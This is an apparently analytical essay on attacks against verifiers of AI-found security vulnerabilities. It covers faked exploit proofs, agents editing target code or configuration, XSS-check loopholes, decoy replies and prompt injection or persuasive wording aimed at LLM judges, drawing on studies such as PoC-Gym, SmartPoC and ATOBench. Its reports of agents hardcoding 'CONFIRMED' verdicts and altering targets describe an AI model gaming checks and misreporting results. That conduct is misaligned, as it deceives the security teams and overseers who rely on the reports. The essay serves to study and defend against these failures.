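OpenAnt then tests the surviving findings by running code. A model writes a test script and instructions for building a container, an isolated environment to run it in. The container must print a verdict such as "CONFIRMED" or "NOT REPRODUCED". If the test crashes, the model receives the error message and can correct its work up to three times.

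OpenAnt marked 144 of the 190 findings as confirmed, which Korda and Evron describe as independent validation of the simulated attack. But a model wrote each test and the environment it ran in, and each test reports its own result. A test could attack a simplified copy of the vulnerable function, or print "CONFIRMED" regardless of the outcome, and OpenAnt has no later stage to catch either problem. Zhao and colleagues counted programs that only imitated the target as invalid PoCs. OpenAnt also deletes the scripts and containers after each run, so nobody can inspect them later.

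Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a longer pipeline, which the internet infrastructure company runs on its own software. Before filing a finding, a finder must name the attacker and the security boundary the attack crosses. It also supplies a patch and a PoC written as a test. The test must run against the original code, because Cloudflare had seen agents fake proofs by changing the source.

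Ordinary code then checks that the cited files exist and that the patch and test are syntactically valid. An isolated agent tries to disprove the finding. It can't file findings, so it has none of its own to defend.

The surviving findings go to a second system with a different model, which uses the company's wiki, tickets and configuration to assess whether an attacker could reach the code in production. It also checks whether the bug is still present in the latest version.

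The file check would catch a report that cites an invented file, but it would pass one that cites a real call to `strcpy` and invents an overflow there. After that, the pipeline depends heavily on the two models making different mistakes. If each model accepts 10% of false findings, 1% get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when both accept the same ones.

A second model used as a verifier can share the first model's biases, although Cloudflare argues that it acts as an unbiased third party. Amazon Web Services, for example, found that most of the models it tested were prone to calling safe code vulnerable. A tester can measure how much the second model adds by giving the same false findings to each model separately and counting how many both accept.

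The second model also relies on the company's records being accurate. If an old wiki page describes an internal service as open to the public, the model may accept a reported attack that no outsider could carry out.

When Cloudflare later prepares a fix, it expects the test to fail before the patch and pass afterwards. This result shows that the test and the patch agree, but both could rest on the same misunderstanding. If a finder wrongly reported curl's support for `file://` addresses as a vulnerability, it could also write a test that failed while the feature worked and a patch that removed the feature.

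Neo, a security testing agent from ProjectDiscovery, combines all three methods. Its verifier agents treat each finding as false and try to reproduce the attack themselves. For XSS, a separate program opens the page in a browser and looks for a planted token in pop-ups or console messages.

For code reviews, Neo uses fixed rules that require evidence on six points, including whether an attacker controls the input and whether the application's own safeguards block the attack. It drops a finding if the evidence on any point is insufficient. ProjectDiscovery stresses that rules make this decision, not a model. But the rules act on entries such as "proven" or "blocked", so a wrong entry leads to a wrong decision. A tester therefore has to attack the step that produces the entries as well as the rules.

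### From assumptions to attack classes

The table matches each kind of verifier with the class of attack that exploits its assumption. For a product that combines several checks, the tester needs test cases from every row that applies and some built to pass all the checks at once.

| Verifier | Evidence it accepts | Assumption | Attack class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary check | The secret string | Only the named vulnerability gives access to the secret | Secret leaked, guessed or reached by another route |
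| Browser check for XSS | A pop-up with the agreed message on the target's host | A flaw in the target let the script in | Script started by other means |
| Timed database requests | A difference in response time | The database ran the attacker's command | Delay with another cause |
| File read by one request | A response that looks like `/etc/passwd` | The text is the target's real password file | Decoy or copied file |
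| File read by general script | The contents of a file that the verifier chose | The script fetched the file from the target | File read from the wrong machine |
| Rerun by a separate agent | The expected signal in a new run | An unaltered target produced the signal | Signal produced by the PoC, or altered target |
| Event and call-stack check | The expected event while the named function is in progress | The function caused the event | Event caused by the PoC's own code inside the function |
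| Model playing an attacker | An attack whose steps the model considers feasible | The model understands the code, and its limits match a real attacker's | Convincing argument with one false step |
| Test written by a model | A verdict printed by the test | The test attacks the real software and reports what happened | Imitation target or fixed verdict |
| Check that cited code exists | Real file names, with a patch and test that parse | A finding about real code deserves further review | Invented flaw in real code |
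| Second, different model | Agreement between the models | The models make different mistakes | Finding that fools both models |
| Model with production records | Wiki pages, tickets and configuration | The records are accurate and current | Misleading or outdated context |
| Any of these | A working demonstration | The owner forbids what the demonstration does | Intended behaviour or ordinary bug presented as a vulnerability |

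## Attacks that fake the evidence of a working exploit

A verifier that requires a working exploit can still accept a demonstration of something else. Dolan-Gavitt warned that cheating is easier for a language model than finding an unknown vulnerability. Most of the fakes below came from agents told to find or prove real flaws, not from people trying to deceive a verifier. Each fake worked because the verifier left an assumption unchecked, and a fairly simple check would have exposed most of them.

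### Pop-ups that the website did not cause

XBOW's browser check for cross-site scripting (XSS) opens a link from the agent and looks for an agreed message. Models found three ways to produce the message without a flaw in the target.

One of them used a link that began with `javascript:`. Most web addresses begin with `http` or `https` and tell the browser to fetch a page, but a `javascript:` address contains a script, which the browser runs itself. XBOW's code did not check for this, so an agent could "validate" a vulnerability by submitting a script instead of a link to the target. The remedy is to accept only `http` and `https` addresses on the target's host. XBOW applies a similar rule to open redirects, flaws that make a trusted site forward visitors to an address the attacker chooses. For these, the first address must be on the target's host and the browser must end up on a domain that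 XBOW has specified.

XBOW's developers had also switched off the test browser's same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading or changing another site's pages. Dolan-Gavitt said this let the model "rewrite history", probably referring to a browser function that lets a script change the address shown for a page without loading a new one. Normally a script can do this only within its own site. With the policy off, a script on another site could display the target's address, and the verifier would attribute the pop-up to the target. The verifier therefore needs a browser with the same protections as a victim's. If the developers must relax a protection to run the test, they can repeat every success in an unmodified browser before accepting it.

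The remaining cheat used the browser's console, a log that web developers read when debugging. XBOW accepted a console message as an alternative to a pop-up because web application firewalls, which filter out suspicious requests, can block the usual pop-up command. But text can reach the console without any attack. If the manuals application logs every search, an agent can search for the agreed message and find it in the console, even though the page never ran the agent's text as code.

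Keeping the message secret would not help, because the agent has to know it to put it in the script. The verifier needs a result that only running code can produce. For example, it could insert two random numbers into the script during the test and require the console to show their product. A page that only logged its input would show the two numbers unmultiplied. Neo, ProjectDiscovery's testing agent, also looks for its token in console messages, so the same attack is worth trying there.

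Dolan-Gavitt considers canaries fairly robust against this kind of cheating because a model cannot easily predict a long random string. The XSS check uses no such secret, and all of its evidence comes from a browser session that the agent helped set up.

### Evidence from the wrong machine

A quoting mistake misled the agent that read its own machine's password file. When an agent types a command, the shell on its own machine interprets it before anything reaches the target server. Quotation marks control which parts the shell leaves alone. If they are in the wrong place, the agent's machine can carry out an instruction meant for the server, and the output can look like the server's reply.

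A verifier that reads only the agent's log treats everything labelled as a response as if it came from the target. Sending the request from a separate machine avoids relying on those labels. As a simple extra precaution, the tool's developer can add a made-up user account with a distinctive name to the agent's machine. Any "stolen" password file that lists this account came from the agent's machine. This check catches only files from that machine, so a decoy on the target would still pass.

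### Programs that imitate the vulnerability

*POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of false proofs. Its system, PoC-Gym, uses a model to write PoCs for publicly known vulnerabilities in Java software. Developers had already fixed these flaws, so the researchers knew where each one was in the code. They chose 20, in projects of about 1,600 to 237,500 lines: five path traversal, five XSS, four command injection, four code injection and two SQL injection.

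For each vulnerability, a model first turned the public description into a goal and a way to check whether it was met. For example, plexus-utils, a library that Java programs use to run commands, handled quotation marks unsafely. The goal was to exploit this to create a file called `/tmp/command-injected`, and the check was whether the file existed afterwards.

An agent with access to the source code then wrote a Java program to carry out the attack. PoC-Gym accepted the program if it finished without an error and printed `[VULN]`. The instructions told the agent to print this marker only after confirming the effect of the attack. After a failure, PoC-Gym returned the program's output and the reasons it failed, and the agent could try again, up to ten times in all.

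In some runs the agent also received a *data-flow trace*, a path through the code from where an attacker's input enters to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file. CodeQL, a tool that analyses code without running it, produced the candidate traces. A model ranked them, and the researchers used up to five for each vulnerability, each in a separate run. In these runs PoC-Gym also recorded which lines the program executed, and rejected any PoC that did not reach the end of the trace.

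Gezgin and colleagues then reran the accepted PoCs and compared the executed lines with the location of the real vulnerability, which the benchmark's creators had identified by hand from the patches. Of 338 runs, 116 produced a PoC that passed the runtime checks. Only 65 of these reached the vulnerable code, covering 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities. The other 51, or 44%, were false successes.

| | Without traces | With traces |
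|---|---|---|
| Runs | 60 | 278 |
| PoCs that passed the runtime checks | 52 (86.7%) | 64 (23.0%) |
| PoCs that also reached the vulnerable code | 22 (36.7%) | 43 (15.5%) |
| False share of apparent successes | 58% | 33% |

The traces seem to have reduced the share of false successes, but Gezgin and colleagues warn that the two settings are not directly comparable. A trace both changes what the agent reads and adds a condition for acceptance, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Each vulnerability also got up to five runs with traces, some with an unsuitable trace, which helps explain the low success rate per run.

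Counting combinations of a model and a vulnerability gives a fairer comparison, with 60 in each setting. Without traces, 22 combinations produced a PoC that reached the vulnerable code, and 30 produced only false successes. With traces, the models had more attempts, and the numbers were 21 and 10. The models therefore reached about as many real flaws with traces as without, but produced far fewer false successes.

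The 44% is not an estimate for current models, because the three tested, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, are all from 2025. Gezgin and colleagues expect that more capable models may do better. Without traces, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, had the most apparent successes, 18 out of 20, but only five of its PoCs reached the vulnerable code. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each had 17 apparent successes, of which eight and nine, respectively, reached it. A developer who chose a model by the runtime checks alone would have picked the one whose PoCs reached the vulnerable code least often.

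The researchers read the PoCs that had missed the vulnerable code. Some had gone wrong because of a vague description or an unsuitable trace. The researchers sorted the errors that arose while writing the PoC itself into five categories:

- In a "hardcoded" PoC, the model writes in the outcome that the attack is supposed to cause. Apache Dubbo, a framework that lets programs call one another over a network, had a flaw that let attackers run scripts. The model's PoC supplied a script engine of its own, with fixed answers, and never used Dubbo's.
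- In a "simulation", the model recreates the vulnerable code and attacks the copy. Plexus-archiver, a library for unpacking archives, could write files outside the destination folder. The PoC contained its own unpacking function with the same flaw, and a comment in the code even described this function as a simulation.
- With "bad validation", the PoC announces success without a good reason. Another PoC for Dubbo looked for a file that a successful attack would have created. If the file was missing, the PoC printed a success message anyway, on the grounds that it had reached the vulnerable code.
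- A "not malicious" PoC gets the expected result by using a feature normally. For Plexus-utils, the PoC simply asked the library to run the standard command for creating a file. The file appeared, but the PoC had not injected anything.
- In a "force-try" PoC, the model stops aiming at a particular flaw and tries whatever it can find. For Apache UIMA, a framework for analysing text, the PoC searched for functions with names such as "unpack" or "extract" and called them with many combinations of inputs.

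No single check stops all five. A verifier that checks that the file exists, instead of relying on a printed message, would reject the second Dubbo PoC but accept the Plexus-utils one, where the file does exist. Recording the executed lines exposes a simulation, because the target's vulnerable code never runs. It may not expose a PoC that calls the right function for an ordinary purpose.

Running the PoC on a patched version of the software helps identify PoCs that only use a feature normally, because a real exploit should stop working after the patch while normal use should still work. The benchmark supplies a patched version of every project, but neither of PoC-Gym's tests requires the PoC to fail on it. Verifying new findings is harder because the only available patch may come from the finder that reported the bug.

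A PoC that calls the vulnerable function with harmless input does not exploit it, but still passes Gezgin and colleagues' stricter test because it reaches the vulnerable code. The true share of false successes could therefore be higher than 44%. It could also be lower, if some PoCs exploited a flaw at a point the benchmark did not mark as vulnerable.

Their example from JeecgBoot, a platform for building business applications, shows how a trace can mislead. The trace ends at a line that logs the words "SQL Injection!" with the suspicious input. That line is in a function that filters input for attacks, so a PoC could apparently satisfy the trace by triggering the filter. In a sample run, the PoC composed a database query itself and printed `[VULN]` after checking only that the query contained the attack text, not what a database did with it.

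A badly chosen trace can also steer an agent away from the flaw. Hutool, a collection of Java utilities, had a flaw in how it unpacked archives, but the trace led to code that lists an archive's files. The agent's PoC printed `[VULN]` if that code ran without an error, or if it raised an error whose message mentioned the folder `/tmp/`.

### Proofs that change the software under test

An agent can also fake a working exploit by altering the target. Cloudflare's engineers saw agents edit source code so that their exploit worked, then report the bug they had created. Checking which lines ran would not reveal this, because the PoC does reach vulnerable code, but that code is no longer the code the company runs.

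Cloudflare's rule that every PoC must run against the original code works only if the verifier fetches its own copy of that code instead of reusing the agent's folder. The verifier also needs its own copies of the libraries and the compiled program, since the agent could have altered those too.

Testing an exploit against the original code is not enough to prove that it works if the agent has changed a setting. PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026), a newsletter from a security training company, summarises the experience of the security firm Securifera. Agents asked to prove that a flaw was exploitable might quietly change the target's configuration, use information that an attacker should not have or alter the original assumptions. The newsletter's author has also seen agents cheat "a lot", but gives no figures.

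PentesterLab recommends enforcing the attacker's starting position, because stating it in the prompt is not enough, and reproducing every successful exploit from that position. For the manuals application, the verifier would start a new copy of the server with its usual settings, then send the request from a machine that holds no passwords or keys. An exploit that depended on a setting the agent had changed or a password it had picked up earlier would then fail.

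Cloudflare's agents also wrote tests that could not fail. One kind of test showed only that `exec()` executes what it is given, which is its purpose, and the agent reported this as a critical vulnerability. Such a test works on unmodified code with unmodified settings. It would give the same result before and after a genuine fix, so comparing the two versions would expose it, unless the patch removed the feature.

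Cloudflare makes that comparison only when it prepares a fix. To stop empty claims earlier, it requires the finder to name the attacker and the boundary. This makes it easier to reject a report that someone with write access to a database can write to the database. But a model selects the attacker and boundary, and another model has to detect when they make no sense.

As an example of a good proof, Cloudflare describes an agent that compiled a 30-line parsing loop and ran it with memory protection enabled. The run showed the loop reading from the wrong part of memory. A program that short is easy to inspect and rerun. But if the agent copied the loop out of a larger application, the test leaves out any check the application makes before the loop starts, so the proof has the same weakness as PoC-Gym's simulations.

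A PoC can replace part of the target without touching its files. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports this in tests of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. A test can define its own version of one of the contract's functions, which runs in place of the original. Models sometimes wrote the reported flaw into the replacement, so the test exploited the model's code rather than the contract's. A replacement could also accidentally repair a real flaw and make a true finding look false.

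Chen, Yan and colleagues built SmartPoC to turn reports about smart contracts into PoCs and check them. Before running a PoC, SmartPoC compares its functions with the target's and removes conflicting copies. To decide whether the attack worked, SmartPoC has a model choose a value that the attack should change, such as the contract administrator's address, and reads that value before and after the attack. If the value changes, a model judges whether the change supports the report.

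To test how SmartPoC handles false reports, the researchers repaired 239 vulnerable contracts but kept the original descriptions of the flaws. Each report was now false, though it described a flaw that had existed in almost identical code. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the PoCs, 121 of them ran, and the before-and-after check rejected 119. With GPT-5-mini, 150 ran and the check rejected 148. A verifier that accepted every PoC that ran would have accepted 51% of the false reports with DeepSeek-R1 and 63% with GPT-5-mini, while SmartPoC accepted fewer than 1% with either.

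SmartPoC did worse on findings that did not come from a repaired benchmark. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, produced 545 findings about 114 recently published contracts, and SmartPoC confirmed 236 of them. Experts reviewed 85 of the confirmed findings and judged 64 real. They also reviewed 113 of the rejections and agreed with 110. If these samples are typical, SmartPoC accepted roughly 16% of the false findings in this set.

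Short reports are one likely reason for the difference. Chen, Yan and colleagues traced 14 of the 20 false confirmations for one tool, whose reports are especially terse, to a model misreading the report. A detailed description of a flaw that has since been fixed may be easier for the verifier to judge than a vague warning, because it specifies exactly what should happen.

The researchers also acknowledge that subtler changes to the target's meaning may get past their checks. For example, a test might use a legitimate call to make the attacker an administrator during setup, then show the attacker doing something only administrators may do. The PoC would contain no replacement functions, and the value would really change. To catch this, the verifier would have to control the setup as well as the attack.

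The size of the override problem is also unclear. When Chen, Yan and colleagues removed the step that deletes conflicting functions, the number of working PoCs on one benchmark fell from 137 of 139 to 57. But that step also repairs outdated commands and library names, so the experiment does not show how often models rewrote the target.

### When the target supplies the false evidence

A server can return false evidence too, for instance because its owner has set up decoys to mislead attackers. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents verify vulnerabilities under these conditions. Their target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop. They placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the shop. The shop carried out every request as usual, but the proxy altered some replies before the agent saw them.

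The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. All five ran in the same coding tool with the same instructions, which told them to treat every reply as untrusted evidence. For each run with altered replies, the researchers did another in which the agent saw the true replies. They ran 15 of these pairs for each model on each of three flaws, for a total of 225 pairs, or 450 runs.

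Whenever the proxy recognised a SQL injection attack, it made a successful login attack look like a failed login and a successful search attack look like an empty list of results. The second flaw let one customer read another's shopping basket. The proxy made the first two such replies look like the customer's own basket, empty, and let the third through unchanged. The third flaw was that the token the shop issues at login contained a hash of the user's password. The proxy removed the hash from the first token only.

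The agent could still find each flaw. For SQL injection, it could write the login attack in a different encoding that the shop accepted but the proxy did not detect.

A run counted as a success if the agent obtained direct evidence of the flaw and reported the flaw as verified, and if the record of its actions supported the claim. Two language models judged the reports without being told whether the replies had been true, and a human expert audited all 450.

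| Flaw | Successes with true replies | Successes with altered replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another customer's basket | 34 of 75 | 30 of 75 |
| Password hash in the login token | 63 of 75 | 44 of 75 |
| SQL injection | 33 of 75 | 0 of 75 |

With the basket, noticing a contradiction could help the agent correct its mistake. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max asked for a second customer's basket and initially called the reply critical. It then noticed that the reply showed the first customer's basket again, asked for a different one and got its proof. With the token, agents had difficulty obtaining a complete copy. They obtained one in 45 of the 75 runs with altered replies, and 44 of those 45 runs ended in a supported report. GPT-5.5's successes fell the most, from 11 to three.

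With SQL injection, verification failed before the agents obtained any proof. In 19 runs they tried a different kind of attack, another part of the shop or an independent check, and none of these worked. They also took a median of 14 more actions than in the paired run, nine of them repeats by the same measure. Doubling the time limit did not help either. In a separate test with Kimi-K2.6, the agent verified the flaw in the product search in 15 of 18 runs with true replies and in none with altered ones.

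Most of these failures are missed vulnerabilities, not bypasses. When an agent's only evidence is failed logins, a report of no flaw fits that evidence. But Chen, Li and colleagues also describe a run in which Qwen3.7-Max made an unsupported claim. After 85 actions, it reported SQL injection as verified because of a search with a percent sign. Databases commonly treat that sign as a wildcard for any text, so the result may have been normal. The shop did have an SQL injection flaw, but the evidence did not come from it. A verifier that accepted the report would have been bypassed. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such claims occur.

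ATOBench's altered replies all hide a flaw. A decoy could instead fake one by returning an invented password file to anyone who tries to steal it. Rerunning an exploit protects against an agent that invents a server's reply, but in both these cases the false reply comes from the server's side, and repeating the request may produce it again. ATOBench's SQL injection rule depended on the content of the request, not on who sent it, so a verifier that sent the same attack through the same proxy would have received the same false reply.

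The verifier needs evidence from somewhere other than the server's replies. Someone testing their own application can check the database log to see whether the injected command ran. They can also put a unique string, called a canary, in the real password file, since an invented file would not contain it. An outside researcher usually can't do either, and can only vary the requests and look for contradictions in the replies.

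## Attacks on a language model that judges the report

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to judge as one stretch of text. When the material is a security finding, the finder's report is both the evidence and part of the prompt, so its wording can change the verdict even when the facts stay the same. Code that compares a string with a canary isn't affected in this way, because it ignores the prose around the string.

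Suppose the manuals application now rejects file names that lead outside its folder, so a report that visitors can read any file is false. The report might still sway a judging model with confident wording, such as a description of the flaw as critical and already reproduced. It might quote misleading material, such as a code comment warning that the page does not yet check file names, which a developer forgot to delete after adding the check. Or it might contain an instruction to the judge to mark the finding as valid, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. Only the instruction requires someone to intend a deception. Finders often write confidently about things that are wrong, and they can also mistake an outdated comment for a current one.

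### The agent's words in the judge's prompt

EthiBench is a program that uses a language model to score AI agents on how many vulnerabilities they find. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) describe the method, which they developed mostly at the Portuguese security company Ethiack. Experts list a target's known vulnerabilities, and the model compares every finding with every entry on the list. In a July newsletter, PentesterLab (2026) warned that the agent's own untrusted report goes directly into the judge's prompt. The documentation published with the code, Ethiack's *From Controlled to the Wild*, supports this. The judge compares the title, description and steps that the agent wrote with the known vulnerability, and answers yes or no.

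The judge in EthiBench checks whether an agent's description of a flaw matches one on a list, not whether the attack works. An agent could guess that a login page is open to SQL injection, invent the steps, and have the finding accepted because the flaw is on the list. That would be a bypass, since the evidence did not come from the flaw. Findings can include a separate evidence field, but the documentation does not list it among the fields the judge uses. EthiBench scores agents and does not guard a product, but a verifier built the same way would have the same weakness.

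The judge may match one finding with several entries, or several findings with one entry. EthiBench then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way of pairing two lists, to find the largest set of matches that uses each finding and each entry at most once. An agent that files one finding so vague that it matches everything therefore gets credit for only one vulnerability. But this step doesn't prevent the agent from filing more vague findings. One of EthiBench's three public targets has 20 known vulnerabilities, and 20 vague findings would earn full marks if the judge matched each of them with every entry.

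### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Misleading material in the code can fool both the finder and the judge, because both read it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a C program that keeps entries in a cache. One function removes an entry's key from the index, releases the entry's memory if nothing else is using it, and then writes the entry's name to a log. The last step can read memory that the program has already released, a flaw called *use after free*.

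A stale comment next to the first step describes it as removing the whole entry. The model that examined the code took this to mean that the step freed the memory, so it reported a use-after-free on the next line, where there is none. A second model, acting as judge, relied on the same comment and missed the mistake. The function did have a vulnerability, so the verdict was right, but a developer who trusted the explanation would have fixed the wrong line.

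This constructed example does not show how often stale comments mislead judges. In a broader study, two security experts checked explanations from four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, that had examined 64 functions with a use-after-free flaw and their patched versions. The models classified between 46% and 60% of the functions correctly, not much better than guessing, and seldom identified the right type of flaw. Between 19% and 34% of the answers relied on claims that nobody could check in the code provided. Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as an earlier vulnerability, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

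Hu and colleagues built VERA to find such errors. It requires the model to produce a structured record instead of free prose. The record has four parts: the variables and memory operations involved, what happens to the memory on each path through the code, whether this breaks the rule for each type of flaw, and the verdict. Eight checks then compare the record with the source code and look for contradictions within the record. Ordinary code performs five of them. A model checks for unsupported assumptions and for places where two names refer to the same memory. The last check uses both code and a model to test whether the verdict follows from the rest of the record.

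In the cache example, the record would omit the steps that release memory and would claim a release where the code shows none. An ordinary program can detect both errors without interpreting the comment.

Hu and colleagues tested the checks by inserting known errors into records. The checks on path labels, changes in memory state and the final verdict caught every error of their type, with few false alarms. The checks for missing variables, operations and steps caught 53% to 71%, depending on the type of flaw. Results for unsupported assumptions, the kind of error a stale comment causes, depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 caught 20% to 47% of them, and Mistral Large caught 90% to 100%.

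On unaltered answers, judges that read free prose missed 87% of the errors that VERA's code-based checks flagged. This figure assumes VERA's flags were correct, but some may have been false alarms.

Hu and colleagues' results give little support for their suggestion that analysts could use VERA to filter out invented vulnerability reports. The checks failed about as often when the model's verdict was right as when it was wrong. The final check, for example, failed for 64% of right verdicts and 59% of wrong ones. A verifier that rejected every finding with flawed reasoning would probably discard true and false findings at similar rates. VERA seems better suited to catching true claims with unsound evidence, which a check of the verdict alone would miss.

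### Two studies of misleading text

Two studies from early 2026 tested whether reassuring text around code would make a model reviewing it miss a real flaw, and their results seem to disagree. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found large effects in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, while Thornton (2026) found almost none in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*.

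| | Mitropoulos and colleagues | Thornton |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 | Eight, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Vulnerable code | 247 files from real projects | 100 short samples written for the study |
| Misleading text | Statement in the review prompt that the code has no flaw of a given type | Comments in the code, such as a claim that a security team approved it |
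| Measure | Yes-or-no verdict, then a check by hand that the model found the right flaw | Automatic search of the answer for keywords |
| Main result | "Vulnerable" verdicts fell by 16.2 to 93.5 percentage points | Miss rate changed by between −5 and +4 points |

Mitropoulos and colleagues tested each model on the same files with five prompts, ranging from a firm statement that the code contained a certain type of flaw to an equally firm statement that it did not. The next table compares results on the vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and under the firm assurance that the code was safe.

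| Model | "Vulnerable", neutral | "Vulnerable", told safe | Right flaw found, neutral | Right flaw found, told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |

Most of the "vulnerable" verdicts that disappeared had not pointed to the right flaw. By the stricter measure, the assurance lowered the models' scores by 3.6 to 27.9 points. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the drop was nine files out of 247. The paper marks that difference as highly significant, but a gap of that size would not normally be significant under the test it names, which compares two proportions. The effect on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku is large by either measure.

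Thornton's comments cited invented tickets and earlier approvals, or claimed that another system already filtered the input. With these comments, the share of flaws detected fell from 95% to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 93% to 92% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 89% to 93% for DeepSeek Chat. None of the eight changes was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, with named reviewers or real vulnerability numbers, worked no better, but Thornton tried them on only 30 samples, and the models solved nearly all of those without comments.

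Thornton's scoring may have hidden part of the effect. An answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, so a model could get credit for repeating a comment about SQL injection while agreeing that there was none. In an audit of 14 answers to the more elaborate comments, one did this. The baseline version of each sample had no comments to repeat, so this error could only make the misleading comments look less effective. It therefore would not cancel out between the two versions, although Thornton argues that scoring errors do because both versions had the same keywords.

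Differences in difficulty probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Thornton's samples were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and ordinary code-analysis tools could detect every flaw. The real files had a median length of 707 lines, and the median fix changed only five. An assurance is more likely to mislead a model when the flaw is hard to see. The models differed too, and Thornton's commercial ones were mostly newer and stronger.

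The placement of the text may also matter, because a model may treat a statement in its instructions as coming from the person who wants the review, and a comment as just part of the code. The strength of the claim mattered for some models. A weaker suggestion that the code was secure hardly affected Gemini or DeepSeek, but cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's "vulnerable" verdicts from 68.4% to 14.6%.

To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same models the same long files, put identical claims sometimes in the prompt and sometimes in a comment, and check whether each answer identified the right flaw. They should also let the attacker revise the text, which Thornton did not do. In a separate experiment that allowed revisions, Mitropoulos and colleagues found that misleading descriptions could lead commercial AI reviewers to pass changes that restored known flaws.

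### From hidden flaws to false findings

A false finding pushes the judge the other way, towards seeing a flaw that is not there. Thornton did not measure false alarms. Mitropoulos and colleagues came closer to testing this. They gave the models 250 patched files and, in one condition, firmly stated that each contained a particular type of flaw. This resembles a report of a vulnerability that developers have already fixed.

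The statement raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's false-alarm rate from 68.4% to 82.0%. The other three models' rates rose by only 0.8 to 3.2 points, but these models already flagged more than 92% of the patched files as vulnerable under the neutral prompt, so their rates had little room to rise. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because a long file can contain another flaw that the patch did not fix.

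Mitropoulos and colleagues conclude that framing hides real flaws much more easily than it creates false alarms. The small increases in false alarms are less reassuring for a verifier, because these models would have accepted most false findings about the patched files without any persuasion. Some models in AWS's benchmark similarly labelled nearly all safe code vulnerable. Framing could raise the false-alarm rate more in a model that was more sceptical to begin with, but neither study shows by how much.

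One response is to have the judge presume each finding false, as ProjectDiscovery's Neo does. The test of the bug-free prompt suggests that this may make a model miss many real flaws when it has only the code to read. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini's reports became very accurate, with eight of nine correct, but it missed the other 239 vulnerable files.

There is less evidence on embedded instructions. One of Thornton's comments ended with an instruction to the reviewer not to flag the code as SQL injection, and comments of this kind had little effect. Thornton left out blunt commands to ignore all previous instructions, reasoning that a human reviewer would notice them before the AI saw the code. That reasoning fails for bug bounties where AI reads each report before a human does, as at HackerOne.

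Thornton also cites work by Keuper in which simple embedded instructions strongly biased AI-written reviews of scientific papers. Thornton suggests that security review is more robust because the code gives the reviewer something definite to check. If so, embedded instructions should be most dangerous where a finding depends on judgement. It is much easier to argue about whether an attacker could realistically obtain a certain password, or whether the owner meant to publish a folder, than about whether a program checks a file name, which is visible in the code.

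### What the remedies cost

One remedy is *blind review*, in which the judge does not see the finder's reasoning. AnyPoC's checker works partly this way. The best evidence for hiding persuasive text comes from Mitropoulos and colleagues' tests of commercial review tools. GitHub Copilot gave the right verdict in all 12 cases that framing had affected when told to ignore the author's description and examine only the code. With Claude Code, deleting the description restored the right verdict in 11 of 16 cases, and also telling it to ignore other text about the change raised that to 15. Some of its reviews still referred to text it had been told to ignore, so deleting text is safer than asking a model to disregard it.

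The judge must still receive the finder's claim. Under the neutral prompt, the four models in the framing study found the right flaw in only about 20% to 41% of vulnerable files, so a judge that had to rediscover every flaw would reject many true findings. A reasonable compromise would be to pass on the file, the line, the attacker's input and the claimed effect in fixed fields, and to withhold the argument and the severity rating. Models can usually supply their claims in such a form, as five of the six models tested produced a usable VERA record at least 97% of the time.

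Removing comments from the code is a cruder defense. Thornton argues against it because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% after the comments were removed, but the data don't establish that removal does harm. The model also scored 89% on code that never had comments, and its four-point gain from the misleading comments was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher after the removal.

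Keeping comments can also help the judge. A comment explaining that a folder is meant to be public could stop it from accepting intended behaviour as a flaw. In one of the tests, Claude Code rejected a dangerous change despite its misleading description, probably because the project's history labelled the original patch a critical security fix. Missing code can be worse than missing comments. When Hu and colleagues asked models whether functions failed to release a resource, such as an open file, the models flagged 75% of the real leaks but also 73% of the safe functions. The models saw only excerpts and tended to assume a leak when the release happened elsewhere.

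A verifier can limit the loss by judging each finding twice, once with the untrusted text and once without it. Thornton tried this with comments, counting a flaw as found if either review found it, and recovered 20 of 57 earlier misses with twice as many reviews. To keep out false findings, the verifier would instead have to accept a finding only if both reviews accept it, which would also reject more true findings.

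Using a different model as the judge, as Cloudflare does, keeps all the context, but the new judge may be persuaded by the same text. In Thornton's tests, only one sample fooled several models with the same misleading comment, which suggests that a second model would often catch such errors. Errors about safe code that merely looks dangerous are harder to catch this way. Hu and colleagues had six models examine 1,468 functions, and all six wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable. Their free-prose judges came from different providers than the models they judged, but still missed most of the errors that VERA flagged.

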